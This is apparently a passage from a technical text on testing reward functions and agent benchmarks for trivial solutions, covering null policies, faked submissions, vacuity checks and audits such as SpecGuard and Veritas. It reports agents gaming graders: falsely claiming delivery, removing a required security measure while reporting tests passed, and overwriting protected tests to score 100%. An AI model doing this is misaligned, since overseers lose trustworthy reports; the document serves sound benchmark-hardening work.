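A designer can tell before training that GF D lets the corridor robot park. The parked policy takes one line to write, and checking it against the formula takes seconds. Most tests for trivial policies likewise apply the specification to something the designer already has or can easily write, such as a useless policy, an imagined run or an altered formula.

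### Scoring policies that do no work

The easiest test is to write a few policies that do none of the intended work and score them with the program that will supply the reward. One should do nothing, one should act at random, and one should always give the same answer. If any of them scores as well as a policy that does the work, the specification has a trivial solution.

In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested a trivial policy on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Li and Shi saw the inaction trap. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had passed 35% of the airline tasks.

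The do-nothing agent passed tasks that the benchmark's designers had deliberately made impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the fare rules and refuses the request. The grader compares the final database with the correct one, which for these tasks is the original database, so it cannot distinguish an agent that checked the rules from one that did nothing. In effect, these tasks contain only a prohibition ("do not change the booking"), which the null policy satisfies.

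If this grader were the training reward, an agent could score higher by doing nothing than by trying to help. Doing nothing averages 0.38. Trying to help averages 0.62p + 0.38q, where p is the share of possible airline tasks the agent passes and q is the share of impossible ones. If the agent wrongly changes the booking in half of the impossible tasks, p must exceed 0.31 for trying to score higher than doing nothing. If it never refuses a request, p must exceed 0.61.

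A grader that also checks the reply can fail an agent that says nothing. But an agent that sends every customer the same polite refusal might still pass the impossible tasks, so the designer should score that policy too. The reply check can also be wrong. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, a language model judged some of the answers and marked an empty reply as correct when the right answer was "N/A".

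Different useless policies expose different faults. On another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader only checked whether the agent's reply contained a piece of database text. An agent that prints the whole database passes these tasks, though a silent agent fails them. A program that always returns the same value can expose weak test inputs. For example, relu(x) returns x when x is positive and 0 otherwise, so a program that always returns 0 passes if every test input is negative.

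Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found that an empty run still passed 5 of τ-bench's 115 retail test tasks, because those tasks required no change to the database and no particular output. In a newer benchmark, *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026), an agent that sent one fixed, uninformative reply and used no tools passed none of 397 tasks. Each attempt has to pass every check that applies to its task. Depending on the task, the checks cover the final state of the simulated services, the agent's last message and whether it followed instructions.

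A score of zero for the null policy is reassuring only if some other policy can pass. When parcels arrived every 12 steps, the null policy failed the corridor robot's specification, but so did every other policy. *Anchor* (2026), a set of 300 tasks in business software, therefore tests both a run without any agent, which received zero reward on every task, and a reference solution, which received full reward on every task. The run without an agent detects tasks that are solved from the start and graders that give reward when work is missing.

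A specification that passes both checks can still reward policies that do only a little work. Some MultiVerse tasks require information that only the user has, yet agents passed 248 of 18,000 attempts at them without consulting the user, usually because a default choice matched the expected answer or the available files hinted at it. The language models that judge the agents' final messages also make mistakes. In a sample of 100 messages, they passed 6 of the 38 that human reviewers found unsatisfactory.

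### Faking the work

An agent can also produce something that looks like work. Zhang and colleagues tested for this on ComtradeBench, their own earlier benchmark, in which an agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result with a short report. They gave the official grader three submissions for the same task, each with a tidy report and log:

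| Submission | Official score | Real records included |
|---|---|---|
| Empty file | 0.648 | None |
| Invented records | 0.987 | None |
| Correct records | 0.987 | All |

The grader checked the format of the submission and whether its records agreed with the agent's own report, but never compared the records with the true ones. In another test, a submission with correct records and a contradictory report lost about 0.4 points. An agent trained on this score would have more reason to write a consistent report than to download the data.

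*EnvOpt* (2026) describes a similar fault in an automatically generated task, where an agent had to deliver audio clips and report truthfully on the delivery. In two recorded runs, the agent tried to deliver the clips before it had permission, and the tool rejected the attempt. The agent apologised and explained the problem in one run, but claimed to have delivered the clips in the other. Both runs received full reward because the grader checked only the final state. A designer can test for this fault by writing two submissions that differ only in honesty and checking that the honest one scores higher.

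### Subtracting a trivial baseline

Useless policies often earn something, which makes raw scores hard to read. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, rescale each score s as

r = (s − b)/(a − b),

where b is the score of a trivial baseline and a is the score of a perfect answer. The baseline then gets 0 and the perfect answer gets 1.

One of their tasks is to rate how likely each of several million texts is to be machine-written. The raw score is the probability that a random machine-written text receives a higher rating than a random human one, with ties counting half. Rating every text 0.5 therefore gives a raw score of 0.5, which rescales to 0, while a raw score of 0.822 rescales to 0.322/0.5 ≈ 0.64. On τ-bench's airline tasks, the GPT-4o agent scores 35% and doing nothing scores 38%, so the agent's rescaled score is (0.35 − 0.38)/0.62 ≈ −0.05.

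Within a single task, rescaling subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number, so it cannot change which policy is best. It makes a strong null policy visible but does not remove it. If the null policy has a perfect score, a = b and the formula divides by zero. This happens on each of τ-bench's impossible tasks, although it does not show up in the average over all the airline tasks. Rescaling also corrects only for the baseline the designer chose. With the empty file as the baseline in ComtradeBench, the invented records still score 0.339/0.352 ≈ 0.96.

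### Ranking runs that people agree about

A null policy can score badly under a reward function that is still dangerous. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 papers that trained simulated cars by reinforcement learning, and developed eight checks for reward functions:

| Problem | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Rewards for a style of driving instead of for outcomes, with no guarantee that they are harmless |
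| Wrong preferences | A higher return for a run that people agree is worse |
| Wrong tolerance for risk | Approval of a gamble that people would refuse |
| Loopholes | A bad habit in a trained agent that raises its return |
| Missing outcomes | Something people care about that the reward ignores |
| Double counting | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Trial and error | Reward weights that someone adjusted until the agent behaved well |
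| Incomplete description | No mention of the reward function, discount factor, ending conditions or length of a time step |

A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while failing one of the others is only a warning. The check for loopholes requires a trained agent, but a designer can compare preferences with only a calculator.

Knox and colleagues compared two imagined cars, one that stays parked and one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. They could calculate both cars' undiscounted returns for nine published reward functions, and seven gave the crashing car the higher return.

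Testing the null policy would probably not have exposed the fault in these seven rewards, because staying parked scored even lower than crashing. This fault can arise when a designer tries to prevent idleness by rewarding progress. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip, loses K points for a crash and earns nothing while parked. Crashing halfway scores 50 − K, which is better than staying parked whenever K is below 50.

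Setting K to 60 corrects the ranking, but it still leaves a reckless reward function. To show this, Knox and colleagues add a successful trip to the comparison and ask how often a car would have to succeed for driving and staying parked to have equal returns. If the car succeeds with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway, the returns are equal when

100p + (50 − K)(1 − p) = 0.

The car then makes p/(1 − p) = (K − 50)/100 successful trips per crash. It also drives half a trip before crashing, so it covers K/10 kilometres per collision. With K = 60, the reward function favours driving for any car that averages more than 6 kilometres between collisions. To raise that threshold to 100,000 kilometres, the designer would need a penalty of a million points.

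None of the nine published rewards demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. The strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 4,666 times as often as that. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

With a crash penalty of a million points, a beginner that crashes on one trip in ten would average about −100,000 points per trip, so it would learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues accept that a learner may get stuck this way, but object to making the final reward lenient to avoid it. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves.

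Giving the car its 100 points only on arrival removes the incentive to crash. A crash then returns −K, which is worse than staying parked for any positive K. Potential-based shaping can still provide feedback along the way. Because every final state has a potential of zero, a car that crashes halfway loses all the shaping reward it has collected, whereas with an ordinary progress reward it would keep 50 points.

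A comparison of runs covers only the runs that someone thinks of, and it works only where people agree on which run is better. Knox and colleagues found that even a simple measure of progress involves a hidden choice that people could dispute. If reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start, though Knox and colleagues would prefer the second. The check also requires a full description of the task, which only one of the ten papers they studied most closely provided. For the other nine, they had to ask the researchers.

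### Changing the formula

The designer can run the vacuity test on a logical requirement by strengthening its formula one part at a time. Each part requires one more run of the model checker, the program that checks whether a system satisfies a formula.

Beer and colleagues developed the test at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa. They reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment (quoted in Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010, *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*). These findings come from one laboratory's experience with hardware in the 1990s, so they do not show how often requirements for learning agents are vacuous.

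The result of a vacuity check can depend on details unrelated to the requirement. Take the formula "whenever p is true, it is also true at the next step" and a system in which nothing ever changes. Under the original definition, the formula is vacuous in p if it still holds when any other statement replaces p, which it does in this system. But if someone adds an unrelated blinking light to the model, replacing p with "the light is on" makes the formula false, so the formula is no longer vacuous. Gurfinkel and Chechik propose a definition that such additions do not affect. Checking it can take much more computation in general, but for linear temporal logic it takes about as much as ordinary model checking.

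Before training, there is no learned policy to run through the model checker, so a designer can check a hand-written policy or examine the specification alone. *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications* (Maoz and Shalom, 2020) takes the second approach for GR(1), the form that links recurring assumptions to recurring guarantees. Its tool looks for parts of a specification that make no difference in any system and identifies which other parts make them redundant. Such parts were common in published benchmarks, and removing them sometimes made synthesis much faster. A redundant part may be harmless, but it can also be a sign that a requirement does not match what its author meant.

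Vacuity tests miss the first trivial policy in the corridor example, parking at the dock. These tests check whether each part of a formula affects whether the policy satisfies it. Replacing D with "false" in GF D gives GF false, which no robot can satisfy. The parked robot fails this stronger formula, so it satisfies GF D non-vacuously.

A better change for recurrence requirements is to replace GF with FG and check whether any policy satisfies the result. If one does, the specification has a resting solution. In the corridor, this requires checking only five cells.

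Designers can also keep the specification unchanged, remove part of a correct solution, and check whether it still passes. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of 106 programming tasks in the benchmark DeepSWE, which has hand-written checks for each task. On 36 of them, the reference solution still received full marks after the auditors removed one block of its changes. Either the checks did not cover that block or the task did not need it. This method can find solutions that leave out part of the work, but because it starts from a correct solution, it does not find policies of a completely different kind.

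### Proving that a task contradicts itself

Sometimes a specification excludes the right solution. If a programming task describes one behaviour and its tests require another, a program that follows the description fails, and the agent can pass only by ignoring the description or tampering with the tests. In *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026), for example, an agent faced with an altered test removed a security measure that the task required it to keep, then reported that all tests passed.

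*Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) sorts audits of benchmarks by what they examine, such as the task's own files, the grader's verdicts or the agent's claims about its work. SpecGuard examines the files, before any agent has run. It uses a language model in three roles:

1. One copy of the model reads the task description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behaviour as a program in Lean.
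2. Another copy translates the tests into Lean without judging whether they are right.
3. A third copy writes a connector that feeds each test's inputs to the specification. Lean then checks whether the specified behaviour fails any test.

If Lean confirms a failure, this proves that no program can satisfy both translations. The first copy works without the tests because it might otherwise reproduce their mistakes in the specification.

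Biyani and Dvijotham altered the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, to contradict the tasks' descriptions. Depending on the model, SpecGuard detected up to 72.8% of the conflicts and certified up to 51.1%. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it wrongly cleared 8.1% of the altered tasks, compared with 39.8% when the same model judged each task by majority vote.

That comparison favors SpecGuard because it can also answer "inconclusive", as it did for 34.9% of the altered tasks. It detected 57.0% of the conflicts, while the simple judge detected 60.2%, and it raised false alarms on 6.0% of unaltered tasks, compared with the judge's 2.3%. Its advantage is that it rarely clears a bad task and often supplies evidence that others can check. A developer who also set aside the inconclusive tasks would stop about 92% of the altered tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones.

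A certificate is reliable only if the translations behind it are accurate. Biyani and Dvijotham examined 60 certificates and judged 52 to be faithful to the task. On 22 real conflicts from public software projects, SpecGuard found nine and certified eight of those. It cleared one task and reached no verdict on the other twelve.

SpecGuard is designed to find tests that contradict the description, by trying to prove that no program can satisfy both. It would not flag tests that are merely too weak, because a correct program still satisfies them. For example, a correct sorting program meets even the contract that accepts an empty list as output. To find the program that returns an empty list, a tool has to search for a program that passes the tests but violates the description.

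### Searching for policies nobody wrote down

In a small enough environment, a designer can test every simple policy. A corridor robot whose action depends only on its current cell can move left, move right or stay in each of the middle three cells, and has two options in each end cell, so there are 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 policies. Starting from the dock, 60 of them satisfy GF D. None of the 60 can keep delivering parcels, because a robot that always leaves the middle cell in the same direction cannot keep visiting both shelves.

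The same search finds no policy that satisfies GF A ∧ GF B, but the formula still has trivial solutions. An exhaustive search covers only the kind of policy it lists, and this one leaves out policies that use memory or randomness. It therefore misses shuttling without parcels, which requires the robot to remember which shelf it visited last, and random movement.

Larger tasks require a search guided by the grader itself. In *Veritas*, a language model reads the grader's source code, finds the points where the result would change, and writes submissions to exploit them. A second model tries to refute each finding, and a fault counts only if a submission successfully exploits it on the real grader. The audit confirmed faults in 27 of 82 tasks. One grader passed a medical analysis in which random numbers had replaced the patients' survival times. Another, for a task about finding relevant genes,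 imposed no penalty for wrong answers, so an agent could safely list every gene.

Such a search finds policies that no fixed list contains, but it can't prove that a specification has no faults, because a stronger model might find one that this model missed. It may also miss faults outside the grader's code. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, the tests were in a password-protected archive. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, so it could replace every test with one that always passes and score 100% without solving any tasks.

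Zhu and colleagues therefore also recommend running a small pilot with existing agents and looking closely at odd results, such as agents that succeed only on the hard tasks. In CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites, one type of attack succeeded in every trial. The attack was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the agents could reach that server themselves, and the grader did not check who had contacted it.
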